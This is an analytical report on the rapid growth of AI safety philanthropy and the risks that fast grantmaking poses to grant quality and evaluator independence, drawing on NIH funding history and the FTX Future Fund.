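NIH's stop was worse than the one in this example because its budget also lost value to inflation, falling 10.9% by 2007 when adjusted by the research price index. NIH cut the number of lab heads on its own campus by 9%. If the budget had kept up with research prices, NIH would have avoided that part of the damage, but young scientists would still have faced a shortage of openings.

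The end of Recovery Act funding was easier to plan for because everyone knew from the start that the money was temporary. NIH could choose projects that would fit into two years and use some of the money to speed up existing ones. It also made some longer commitments. The heart institute, for example, planned to fund new investigators up to the 35th percentile and pay for their later years from its normal budget.

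Freeman and Van Reenen proposed that governments choose the level of research they want, as a share of national income, and move towards it smoothly. They also suggested adding a little to each grant for universities to save, so that labs could keep going when growth slows. Alberts and colleagues wanted Congress to publish a five-year spending plan and update it every year, because they had seen budget increases "always rapidly absorbed" by institutions that then needed still more. The plan wouldn't bind Congress, but it would give universities some warning before they hired people or borrowed to build.

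## How fast is AI safety funding growing, and what drives the pace?

Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety doubled from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, whereas the NIH budget took five years to double. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving expected its commitments for the year to pass $1 billion, about six times the 2024 figure. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

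These figures cover technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (bringing new people and organisations into the field). They exclude global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity. Coefficient committed $30 million to biosecurity in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

Coefficient expected to give about $2 billion to all causes in 2026, half of it through GiveWell, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. That total looks out of date, because the money for GiveWell, AI safety and biosecurity already adds up to more. Coefficient described the increase for GiveWell as a one-off surge, but it plans to keep increasing its AI safety funding as long as it finds projects worth supporting.

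### Promises are running ahead of payments

All of Coefficient's totals are commitments, and many of the new grants last several years. It recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. These two grants add $138 million to Coefficient's commitments, but they would pay out about $58 million in the first year if the payments were spread evenly. Spending by AI safety groups has therefore probably grown more slowly than the totals.

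The grants are also getting bigger. Most of Coefficient's grants of over $20 million for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI and biosecurity, were made in 2026. Redwood had received $36.6 million as recently as November 2025, and Epoch's renewal is more than double its support over the previous four years. A few grants this large can greatly raise one month's total, so August's total isn't a guide to the rest of the year.

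Coefficient's public database shows the same trend. The *AI safety funder bulletin* counts 189 grants worth $324 million from Coefficient's main AI fund in 2025, an average of $1.7 million. By November 2026, the database listed 75 grants for the year, averaging $3.2 million. The true average may be higher, since the database omitted the new Redwood grant and the $160 million for Resolution.

### The other funders

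The bulletin also estimates what the other funders give to AI safety. The figures below are in millions of dollars, and the staff numbers include a share of people in operations and communications.

| Funder | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | 75 |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | 3 |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | 18 |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | 11 |
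| Astralis Foundation | not known | 100 | 12 |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | 10 |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | 2 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 15 | 40 | 1 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Four smaller funders | 7 | 33 | 6 |
| Total | 566 | 1,852 | 140 |

The total roughly triples in a year, but it's a rough guide because the table mixes grants, recommendations and plans, and counts some money twice. For example, Coefficient gave BlueDot Impact $25.6 million in 2025, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The table's 2025 figure for Coefficient is higher than Coefficient's own figure because it includes a second fund, which covers global catastrophic risks more broadly.

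Some of the 2026 figures are also on the high side. Longview, which advises wealthy donors on their giving, directed more than $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 total. The $200 million figure for its 2026 giving comes from a job advertisement that it has since removed, and it now says only that it expects the year to be "substantially bigger". Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, plans to give up to $100 million across all its areas, which include animal welfare.

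The Survival and Flourishing Fund's growth shows how much funding depends on one donor. Its yearly total stayed between $33 million and $41 million from 2023 to 2025, when the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for its grants. In 2026 the fund recommended $63.1 million in its main round, far more than the $14 million to $28 million it had expected. Tallinn is funding $34.1 million of that, about the same as the year before. The other $29 million comes from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also pays for most of Coefficient's grants.

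Other funders have shrunk. The Long-Term Future Fund, which backed individuals and small projects, gave $5 million to $6 million a year until 2024 but only $1.2 million in 2025, and it closed in August 2026. The Navigation Fund, a foundation set up by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Jed McCaleb, announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived.

### Government programmes

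Government funding for outside research is much smaller. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced AI models, runs the Alignment Project, a fund of more than £27 million for alignment research. Some of that money is private, from backers including Schmidt Sciences, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft, and nobody has published how much each gave. The whole fund is less than a twentieth of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026.

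In the US, the defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation run AI Forge, which pays universities to study how to interpret and control AI systems. Its latest round offers one-year awards of about $1.5 million each. Companies also give in kind. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised computing power, which it valued at $250 million over five years, for British research on the safety and security of AI agents.

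### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation could become much larger than all these funders combined. Its interest in OpenAI was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, making it the largest US charity by assets, according to a New York Times report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). But very little of that is cash. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) lists $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares. The foundation began 2025 with about $14 million.

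It granted about $41 million to more than 200 organisations in 2025. Almost none of this was for AI safety. In December it announced $40.5 million for community nonprofits to support AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity, according to WTOP.

In the spring of 2026, OpenAI said the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs and the economy, AI resilience and community programmes. It presented this as an early part of a $25 billion commitment to AI resilience and curing diseases. At $1 billion a year, that commitment would take 25 years to fulfil.

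The foundation has kept up with its one-year goal, at least in commitments.

| Date in 2026 | Grants approved | Money paid out |
|---|---|---|
| Late September | More than $750 million | Nearly $200 million |
| Early December | $1 billion | Several hundred million |

The September figures are in the bulletin, and the December ones come from 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese summary of the New York Times report. The goal counts approved grant agreements, so the foundation has reached it months early, although grantees have not yet received much of the money.

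It is hard to tell how much of this money is for AI safety. The largest sums announced early in the year were for other purposes. Sources' *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out* mentions $100 million for using AI against Alzheimer's disease and $250 million for research on the economic effects of AI. The resilience programme covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on children. The foundation said in June that it was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, but by 1 November it had not published a list of them. The bulletin's estimate of $250 million for 2026 is therefore a guess, and only part of the resilience money will pay for work that Coefficient would call AI safety.

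### What Anthropic's founders and staff have promised

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three main sources of charitable money.

- The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns, holds 5% of its shares. They were worth about $74 billion on 23 November.
- Employees have pledged about $23 billion in shares, and the company's matching gifts could add roughly $53 billion, at a price of $95 a share.
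- The seven co-founders' pledge to give away 80% of their equity was worth $112 billion at the listing price of $83.

The first two sources were worth about $156 billion at $95 a share. By 23 November the share price had fallen to $87.64, which reduced their value to about $144 billion. That $12 billion loss in a few days was more than six times what all the funders in the bulletin expect to give to AI safety in 2026. TNW points out that if the value of AI companies falls, so will the budget for independent scrutiny of them.

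Very little of this money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The co-founders may have to wait up to a year after the listing, though they can release part of their holdings after about six months. The company hasn't announced a timetable for the Public Benefit Fund.

It is also unclear how much will go to AI safety. The company has separately promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people in nonprofits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. Its spending closest to AI safety is $40 million in 2026 for Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but that counts as political spending, not charity. The US Treasury secretary said at least one co-founder plans to donate to the Trump Accounts savings programme for children, according to an Associated Press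 story on AsiaOne.

A widely quoted forecast by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, puts new giving from AI wealth at about $37 billion a year. It assumes that donors pay out 10% a year of the $370 billion held by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees. The forecast covers giving to all causes. If a twentieth of the money went to AI safety, it would add as much as the field's funders expect to give in 2026.

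### Which payout rules apply?

The 5% payout rule for US private foundations doesn't apply to the OpenAI Foundation, which the New York Times notes is not a private foundation. The rule would otherwise require it to give away more than $8 billion a year, based on its assets at the end of 2025. The foundation has approved $1 billion in 2026, about 0.6% of those assets.

Good Ventures, the private foundation that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna set up, does have to follow the rule. But the rule puts little pressure on Coefficient's AI safety grants, because Good Ventures can meet it by funding other causes, such as malaria nets.

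Many Anthropic employees are likely to use donor-advised funds. A donor gives shares to a charity that runs such a fund, normally gets the tax deduction straight away, and later recommends which organisations should receive the money. Canelakes notes that these funds have no annual payout requirement. An employee could make a large gift in 2027 without any AI safety group receiving a dollar for years.

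The Public Benefit Fund is a limited liability company, not a private foundation, so the 5% rule doesn't cover it either. The co-founders' pledges aren't legally binding. In its filing with the US markets regulator, Anthropic describes them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of what the co-founders intend.

Public money has the strictest deadlines. British government departments normally lose most of what they haven't spent by the end of March, although the Treasury lets them carry over a small share. In the US, Congress usually gives DARPA and the National Science Foundation two years to commit their research money, longer than the one-year limit behind the September rush. So the use-it-or-lose-it rules that harmed US contracting apply to only a small part of AI safety funding.

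### What puts pressure on each funder

Of the four sources of disbursement pressure, only the belief that time is short is a serious concern at Coefficient. Other AI safety funders are in a different position.

| Funder | Main source of pressure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Belief that time is short | Its stated reasons for moving faster |
| OpenAI Foundation | Volume target | At least $1 billion approved within a year |
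| Longview, Astralis | Volume target | $200 million and $100 million for 2026 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | Belief that time is short | Set up to fill urgent gaps quickly |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Promised payout | €50 million over three to seven years |
| UK AI Security Institute, AI Forge | Expiring money | Government budgets |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, Macroscopic | Little | An estimate and an upper limit, not targets |
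| Anthropic's founders and staff | None so far | Locked shares and revocable pledges |

The volume targets are probably the most worrying, because a funder that misses a publicly announced sum will look as if it has failed. Astralis aims to make $100 million in grants in 2027. The OpenAI Foundation's $1 billion target is easier to defend because it is tiny next to the foundation's assets, but its resilience team was still small in August. The GTR fund, which a German technology investor launched in September 2026, has a much more flexible commitment, which it can meet by spending anywhere from about €7 million to €17 million a year.

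Private funders can also be slow, because missing their own deadlines has no consequence except that applicants have to wait. Schmidt Sciences ran three calls for AI safety proposals in 2026 and expected to decide on two of them by the summer, but by 1 November it hadn't announced any winners.

Coefficient can keep whatever it doesn't spend, but it expects each new grantmaker to move more than $30 million in the first year, which is a softer volume target. Staff can feel judged by the amount they give away even when an organisation puts quality first.

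### How Coefficient sped up

In its review of 2024, Coefficient said that its spending on technical AI safety had grown too slowly, partly because it struggled to hire senior people. In spring 2026, two managers led a project to speed up its grantmaking.

Shorter investigations let each grantmaker handle more grants and shorten the wait for applicants. Requiring active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator moves decisions closer to the staff who know most about a project. The word "active" suggests that other senior staff may still be able to object, but a grant no longer has to wait for each of them to approve it. Coefficient also cut other steps, especially for grants clearly above its bar.

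The fastest example it gives is a $10 million grant to Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician who is setting up an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Coefficient approved the grant 12 days after the first conversation, whereas its investigations have usually taken one to three months.

Some of that speed is easy to justify. A funder doesn't need weeks of reference calls to establish that a Fields medallist is good at mathematics, and other mathematicians are likely to listen to him. His medal is little evidence that he can run an institute, but the grant is an initial one, so Coefficient can look at how the institute is doing before it gives more. The $10 million is also only about 1% of what Coefficient expects to commit this year.

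Coefficient gives two main reasons for moving quickly. First, many experts now expect transformative AI sooner than they used to, perhaps within a few years. The head of its AI safety and biosecurity work also expects it sooner now, citing rapid progress in AI, AI companies' revenue growth and daily use of the tools. Second, Coefficient expects more donors to arrive and wants groups to be ready for their money, though it admits that nobody knows how much will come or when.

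Coefficient thinks most of its AI work would be worth doing even if transformative AI were a long way off, so it doesn't rely entirely on the first reason. One team plans specifically for the next few years, and the others hedge across different possibilities.

Coefficient also says that its aim is not to move money, and that it puts impact first when the two conflict. It expects to keep turning down many proposals, "even good ones", so it can concentrate on its most important bets. This is the right policy, but it's hard for outsiders to check. The announcement opens with dollar figures, which Coefficient calls a proxy for the number of good opportunities it is finding, but those figures would look the same if it had lowered its standards. Its rejection rate and the results of its earlier grants would be a better test, but the announcement doesn't give figures for either.

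### How many people choose the grants?

In March 2026, a former Coefficient grantmaker estimated that roughly 30 to 60 people in the world worked full-time on investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 counting programme leaders, advisers and people in similar jobs. The grantmaker spent about 20 minutes on the estimate and had low confidence in it.

If 30 to 60 people had handled the $566 million in the table for 2025, each would have handled about $9 million to $19 million. The same number of people would each have to handle $31 million to $62 million in 2026. The real increase is smaller, because funders have been hiring. Coefficient's AI-focused grant teams have 43 people, according to the bulletin, or about $23 million per person for the $1 billion Coefficient expects to commit.

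Coefficient's technical AI safety team shows that staff and money can grow together. It made about $40 million in grants in 2024 and more than $140 million in 2025, while its headcount roughly tripled to three investigators. The amount per investigator rose only from about $40 million to $47 million, though even $40 million is a very large sum for one person to oversee.

Dollars per person is also an imperfect measure of how rushed grantmakers are, because someone making five $10 million grants may have no more decisions to make than someone making five $2 million grants. Coefficient's database suggests that its AI grants are becoming larger but not more numerous, although the 2026 records are incomplete. If so, staff would have about as much time per grant as before, but each mistake would cost more.

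At the other extreme, BlueDot made 1,276 grants worth $9.15 million by 1 November, or about $7,000 each, almost all of them in 2026. None of its 18 listed staff had a job title that mentioned grants. Spending a day on each grant would take one person five years, so BlueDot can't investigate them as Coefficient would, and it probably shouldn't for grants this small.

Some funders get around the shortage by using people who have other jobs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had 12 part-time recommenders for its 2026 main round, and Lightcone Commons had confirmed 15 part-time evaluators by November. The Survival and Flourishing Fund also gives about 40 people budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each for fast grants, about $20 million in total, up from $4 million when the scheme began. An estimate of full-time grantmakers barely counts people who do this work for a few weeks a year, so it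 probably understates how much judgement the field can draw on.

Hiring more full-time staff is slower. In September 2026, Coefficient said that it was hiring aggressively and that staff time was its main constraint. By mid-October its careers page listed no open roles, perhaps because it was between hiring rounds. At the start of November, the OpenAI Foundation was advertising 15 jobs, including two in AI resilience.

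Anthropic's employees will be able to give away most of their shares from next spring, which leaves little time to train people to advise them. They can put the money in donor-advised funds and choose grantees once enough good grantmakers are available, but there is a risk that the money will stay in the funds for years.

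## How could fast growth lower the quality of AI safety and evaluation grants?

So far, the people making the grants don't think quality has fallen. A member of Coefficient's technical AI safety team reports in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* that the spread of impact per dollar stayed about the same while the team and its grants tripled. The team thinks it is funding about three times as many excellent projects and three times as many marginal ones. One researcher asked for $10,000 of computing for an experiment. After a few conversations, he and a colleague had $1 million to start something ambitious in software verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that programs do what they should.

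These grantmakers know the projects best, but they are judging their own grants, most of which are too recent to assess. The $1 million grant could have come from spotting talent early or from having a lot of money to give out, and what can be said about it today would fit either explanation.

Peter Favaloro, who set up a technical grantmaking team when Coefficient was still Open Philanthropy, said a shortage of grantmakers had held back its funding. But he also said that when his colleagues looked for missed opportunities, they found surprisingly few excellent projects that were ready to start. If that is still true, a much larger budget has to go to weaker projects unless staff help create strong new ones, which takes far more of their time.

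The Long-Term Future Fund's acceptance rate nearly doubled as the fund grew. In 2020 it supported 34 of 211 applications (16%), with about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it supported 263 of 878 (30%), with about $9.1 million, according to *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund*, by its former chair. The average grant stayed at around $35,000 to $40,000. Either the applicants improved a great deal as their numbers quadrupled, or the fund lowered its bar. The former chair thinks the fund did good overall, but these figures can't show whether the later grants did as much good as the earlier ones.

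### Reviewers who know the same people

In 2025 the director of a small Washington advocacy group looked up the careers of AI safety grantmakers at five funders: Open Philanthropy, Longview, Macroscopic, the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The director was not a neutral critic, because all five had refused to fund the group, which was closing.

In the census, which relied on public profiles, the critic counted the equivalent of five political advocates, against 19 people whose background was mainly in research. One person who clearly had several years of experience in political advocacy counted as a full advocate, five possible cases counted as half an advocate each, and ten people with about a year of political work counted as 15% of one each. The critic also found nobody on the AI safety teams who had made grants at a traditional foundation. Longview employed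 a former Carnegie Corporation grantmaker, but he worked on nuclear weapons.

The critic had earlier estimated that the field had about three researchers for every advocate working on US AI policy, and concluded that former researchers were funding people like themselves. The ratio of researchers to advocates among grantmakers depends on the weights. It falls from nearly four to one to about two to one if all five possible cases count as advocates, and rises above five to one if the ten people with a year of political work don't count at all. But the census can't show that grantmakers' backgrounds caused the funding pattern, because a funder who had good reasons to prefer research would also hire people who understood research.

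The critic sent a draft to the five funders before publishing it. Several corrected factual errors, but none gave an answer that satisfied the critic. One grant manager replied that public complaints like this would make it harder to recruit people with political experience. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that the fund deliberately used people with different principles, and that no functional fund had formal criteria for its grants. The critic, who had spent five years running grant competitions for homelessness services with published scoring rules, disagreed. In its rejection letter, Open Philanthropy said it doubted the group's political aptitude and found its lobbying record too weak. That judgement about one applicant may well have been right, but a funder needs colleagues with political experience to make judgements of this kind.

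In 2016 Open Philanthropy acknowledged that its approach could leave many decisions to an insulated group of people who reinforced each other's views, and that its staff sometimes found it hard to separate the case for a grant from the relationships around it.

Fast growth could lead grantmakers to favor applicants with connections, because strangers take longer to check. One grantmaker in the field has said that people inside the community, or with obvious credentials, are often much easier to evaluate than applicants without connections, though being too insular is probably bad for the community in the long run. Hiring quickly may not make the field less insular either. In the comments on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, the Coefficient team leader gave four examples of grantmakers who did well after joining straight from university or graduate school, citing as evidence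 that they had contributed to strategy and "moved tons of money". Another commenter pointed out that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford.

There is decent evidence that AI safety reviewers have similar backgrounds, and some first-hand testimony that unfamiliar applicants take more time to assess. The claim that this lowers the value of the grants still rests on argument alone. Testing it would require following up the unfamiliar applicants whom funders rejected, as well as the people they funded.

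### Too few mentors and researchers

Newcomers to AI safety usually learn by working under an experienced researcher. Funders can add trainees within months, but developing a new mentor takes years. Suppose each mentor spends eight hours a week on four trainees. If funders pay for twice as many trainees with the same mentors, each trainee gets one hour a week instead of two, though the training programmes will still report record numbers of graduates.

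Funders also want the mentors to review grants, and AI companies want to hire them. One researcher who sent Coefficient a list of about ten strong candidates for grantmaking jobs found that many didn't want to leave research, though they would have been glad to choose grants part-time. Part-time regranting keeps them in research but still takes time from their other work.

AI companies heavily influence the pay needed to hire these people. In an online discussion of grantmakers' pay, one participant guessed that even a highly competitive nonprofit salary is about a third of what a technology company pays. A charity can therefore raise salaries a lot without hiring many people away from the companies, and the raise also goes to staff who would have stayed anyway.

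The evidence that a funding boom can go partly into higher pay comes from other sciences, such as physics during US defence build-ups, so for AI safety the effect is only plausible. There are also signs that AI safety groups could use more money. A commenter on Coefficient's hiring post said that five organisations, including METR and MATS, could each use another $10 million well. The team leader replied that a group may be able to use more money productively and still not meet Coefficient's bar for funding. If Coefficient's staff keep to that standard, a shortage of talent should lead first to unspent money and only later to weak grants.

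### Applications written with AI

A well-written proposal used to be some evidence that the applicant had thought hard about the work, because writing one took weeks. AI models can now produce a fluent plan, a realistic budget and a list of risks in minutes. As a result, reviewers have more applications to read and learn less from each one.

In the earlier model of review, the average quality of the funded projects is proportional to r, the correlation between review scores and true quality. If AI help for weak applicants cut r from 0.5 to 0.4, the average quality of the top-scoring tenth would fall by a fifth, even with the same applicants and the same reviewers.

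Medical research offers some evidence that AI tools can increase the number of grant applications. In 2025 NIH limited each lead scientist to six applications a year, after some had submitted large numbers that AI tools might have written. One had submitted more than 40 in a single round. Nobody has shown a similar increase at an AI safety funder, and the big rise in applications to the Long-Term Future Fund began before chatbots were in wide use.

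The danger is probably smallest for funders that meet their applicants, as Coefficient does. It is greater for small, fast grants, where the written application may be most of what a reviewer sees. Funders can ask for a prototype or early results instead of a description. AI tools can help produce those too, but funders have less reason to mind if the result works.

### Few results to learn from

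A health charity that pays for malaria nets can later count malaria cases. The critic of grantmaking staff argued that funders of AI policy work get almost no feedback of this kind, since their aim is to prevent a catastrophe that either happens or doesn't. Publications and citations are easy to count but hard to connect to that aim. A manager at the Long-Term Future Fund once suggested comparing projects by how much each reduced the probability of a catastrophe, but later decided that such estimates were too hard to get right and that grantmakers mostly had to rely on their best judgement.

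The problem is smaller for technical research, because a funder can check whether a method for detecting deception in AI models works on a new model, or whether other researchers use a tool. Coefficient's staff say they have learned from more than a decade of watching what their grants achieved, partly through private information that grantees share, but outsiders can't see how accurate the staff's forecasts were. In 2017 Open Philanthropy promised $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. One commenter on the hiring post called that grant "fairly terrible with the benefit of hindsight" and said that public reflection on what went wrong would help more than hiring more talent.

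Fast growth weakens feedback even without secrecy, because much of the money is too recent to have shown results. If Coefficient commits $1 billion to AI safety in 2026, about two-thirds of its commitments since the start of 2024 will be less than a year old at the end of December, and only 11% will date from 2024. Staff would therefore be choosing large grants mainly on what they learned from a much smaller set. NIH had to wait five years for the first comparisons of its Recovery Act projects, even though its grantees publish constantly.

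### A test can be on time and measure the wrong thing

A funder can easily tell whether a grantee has delivered an AI evaluation, but the finished test may not measure what its name suggests.

Suppose a funder wants to know whether an AI model could help an amateur make a dangerous chemical. The grantee can't let anyone try, so it writes 200 multiple-choice chemistry questions, and the model scores 85%. That score may overstate the danger if the model saw similar questions in training but can't help when an experiment goes wrong. A different model may score badly but be very good at guiding a beginner through each step, which the questions didn't test. Researchers use the term "construct validity" for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure.

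Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, checked how much attention researchers pay to construct validity. A team of 29 experts reviewed 445 articles from leading machine learning and language processing conferences that each presented a benchmark, a standard test for comparing language models. They recorded what each benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring method and its creators' conclusions.

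Only 16% of the benchmarks used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models. About 27% relied on data chosen for convenience, such as questions from existing exams. The reviewers give the example of a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. Its questions use easy numbers, so a model's score won't predict how well it does harder arithmetic.

The missing statistics matter because a difference between two models' scores could easily be due to chance. If one model gets 80 out of 100 questions right and another gets 84 on a separate sample of 100, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, too large to tell which model is better. With 1,000 questions each and the same percentages, the margin falls to about 3.4 points, and the second model is probably better. Asking both models the same questions usually narrows the margin too. None of this costs much money,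 but it takes someone's time.

Psychologists already had ways to check whether a test measures what it should. Two tests of the same ability should rank people in roughly the same order, and tests of different traits, such as memory and kindness, shouldn't agree so closely that they seem to measure the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) attempts to apply these checks to 56 AI benchmarks.

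Bean and colleagues found that weak tests are common even among academic benchmarks that passed peer review at the best conferences, so a funder shouldn't assume that a competent team will produce a valid test. Their review included many benchmarks unrelated to safety and didn't compare rushed projects with slow ones, so it doesn't show that haste makes tests worse.

The number of tests delivered is therefore a bad measure of what an evaluation grant achieved. A team paid by the test will do best by reusing old exam questions and skipping the comparison with human experts. Writing new questions and making that comparison are discretionary steps that teams drop first under time pressure, and a reader of the final report will rarely notice their absence. Governments did something similar with EU recovery money when they chose milestones they were sure to reach.

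A bad safety test can also do more harm than a useless study. If it wrongly suggests that a model lacks a dangerous skill, a company may release the model with fewer safeguards, or a regulator may become less strict. A funder could reduce this risk by setting aside part of each grant for a second team to check the test, or by holding back the last payment until the grantee has shown that the scores predict something outside the test. Both would slow the work, and a test that arrives after a model's release cannot influence the decision to release it.

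### Money from the companies under test

An evaluator who depends on an AI company for money has reasons to be gentle even if no one asks. The company might not renew the grant after an embarrassing report. The evaluator's staff may choose questions the company will find useful over ones it would rather avoid. Even if the funding doesn't influence the work, readers have a reason to discount a favourable result, and much of an independent test's value depends on people believing it. Accountants have the same problem when the companies they audit pay them.

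METR refuses payment from AI companies for its tests, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Nobody can test an unreleased model unless the company allows it, which gives the company some influence because it can decline to cooperate next time. The same concern about influence would also require METR to refuse money from the OpenAI Foundation, whose wealth consists almost entirely of OpenAI shares.

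Refusing money from AI companies was easier when there was little of it. If most new giving comes from OpenAI and Anthropic wealth, evaluators who refuse it will compete for staff against groups that accept it. It is also hard to decide which money to refuse. An employee's personal gift of Anthropic shares isn't company money, and the employee may care more about honest testing than anyone else. Yet the donor's remaining shares lose value if a test of Anthropic's latest model goes badly, and the donor's future gifts may shrink too.

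Older funders aren't entirely independent of AI companies either. Dustin Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn both invested in Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, so evaluators who depend on grants from Coefficient or the Survival and Flourishing Fund may be funded by early investors in a company whose models they test. This tie is much weaker than a fee from Anthropic would be, because staff or recommenders stand between the donor and the grantee, and Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook long before he invested in Anthropic.

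Some campaigners also worry about which work will get funded. They expect donors from Anthropic to favour technical research over campaigns for strict regulation or a halt to AI development, because the company's strategy assumes that safety research can keep pace with it. This is a forecast about people who have given little so far. Anthropic has spent money on campaigning for AI safeguards, but this is only weak evidence against the forecast, because a company can support some regulation and dislike other kinds.

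Funders can protect evaluators' independence by giving multi-year grants, keeping donors out of decisions about what to test and publish, and making sure no single company supplies a large share of the budget. Government funding also helps, but it can be mixed with company money. For example, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all back the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project.

### The FTX Future Fund

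The field has already had one sudden boom. In February 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund for work on humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety. The fund planned to distribute at least $100 million that year and could in principle deploy up to $1 billion, according to its *Announcing the Future Fund*. The $100 million was a volume target, but spending above it would depend on the number of outstanding opportunities.

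The Future Fund passed the target within about four months. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, made through three channels.

| Channel | Grants | Money | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | $185,000 |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | $377,000 |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73 million | $2.9 million |

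AI accounted for 76 of the grants but only about $20 million. The five people who signed the update had moved roughly $26 million each in four months, close to the $30 million that Coefficient expects a new grantmaker to exceed in a year.

The open call gave applicants three weeks and drew more than 1,700 proposals. The fund decided on about 88% of them within roughly two weeks. First reviewers gave a fifth of the proposals at least 6 out of 10, and about 60 of the 69 winners came from that group. Rejecting the weakest proposals and approving the strongest was quick. Most of the effort went into arguing over borderline cases, and the process took about twice as long as the team had hoped.

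The fund also wanted founders from outside its circle, but most of the interesting applications came from people who already worked in its areas or belonged to the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. A commenter suggested that three weeks was too short for an outsider with a full-time job to work out a fundable plan. If so, the short timeline narrowed the pool of applicants before review began.

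The FTX Future Fund recruited more than 100 people to make grants on its behalf and gave them budgets from $100,000 to a few million dollars. Staff usually approved their choices within 72 hours, after checking mainly for possible harm and conflicts of interest. The terms in *Announcing the Future Fund's Regranting Program* put pressure on these regrantors to disburse money, because their budgets expired after six months and their pay depended on the volume as well as the quality of their grants.

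Yet the regrantors did not rush to spend early on. By mid-June they had used $31 million of more than $100 million, and over half had made no grants. They had little to lose by leaving money unspent, since no office or future budget depended on spending it. They might still have rushed in September.

Speed helped in at least one case. A regrantor found a law student who had written a promising paper on biological weapons and had a pending offer from a law firm. The fund approved a grant within 24 hours, in time for the student to choose biosecurity work instead.

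The staff-led channel was the most conventional and moved more than half the money. Its largest grants included $15 million to Longview and about $14 million to the Centre for Effective Altruism. Beckstead and colleagues had expected that the best of these projects would mostly have found money elsewhere. Despite its experiments, the fund moved most of its money as a hurried funder would, through a few large grants to groups its staff knew.

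### What the fund shows about fast review

Beckstead and colleagues thought the regranting had gone better than expected. Few of the grants looked clearly poor to them, and they would probably have been happy to make about 80%, by value, without deferring to the regrantor. They might have refused the rest, worth about $6 million. Some of those grants may have been the most useful, because regranting was meant to find projects that staff would miss.

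All of this was the fund's own assessment, made after a few months, of projects that had barely begun. The team planned a systematic review for the autumn and a standard method for estimating cost-effectiveness. It had also partly randomised who received a budget and who could only recommend grants, which might have allowed a fair comparison of the two groups, but FTX collapsed before the team could publish such a comparison.

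The fund is therefore good evidence about workload but not about quality. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, not counting the regrantors' own hours. Nobody knows whether the fast grants did worse than slower ones would have.

### What the collapse shows about relying on one fortune

The fund ended because FTX collapsed, not because of its grants. FTX had been using customers' deposits to prop up Sam Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The fund's team had resigned the day before, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its promised grants. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later.

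The foundation had named three other major donors, Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. All three worked for Bankman-Fried's companies, so all four donors' wealth came from a single source.

Grantees who had already received money from FTX risked having to return it. US bankruptcy law lets the managers of a failed company reclaim some payments made in the two years before it failed, including gifts, because the company got nothing of equal value in return. A charity that acted honestly may still have to repay money it has already spent on salaries. Effective Ventures, the parent charity of the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to pay back about $26.8 million, the full amount it had received from FTX sources in 2022. FTX's new managers also went to court for information about $6.5 million paid to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. The Alignment Research Center,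 where METR began as a project, decided to return its $1.25 million grant.

One commenter on a later funding forecast recalled that many people had left their jobs to start AI safety groups in 2022, then found that funding had returned to its old level, with more applicants and a much higher bar. The commenter guessed that hundreds might have made career decisions they regretted, but had no data. Something similar happened more slowly to biomedical researchers after the NIH's budget doubled.

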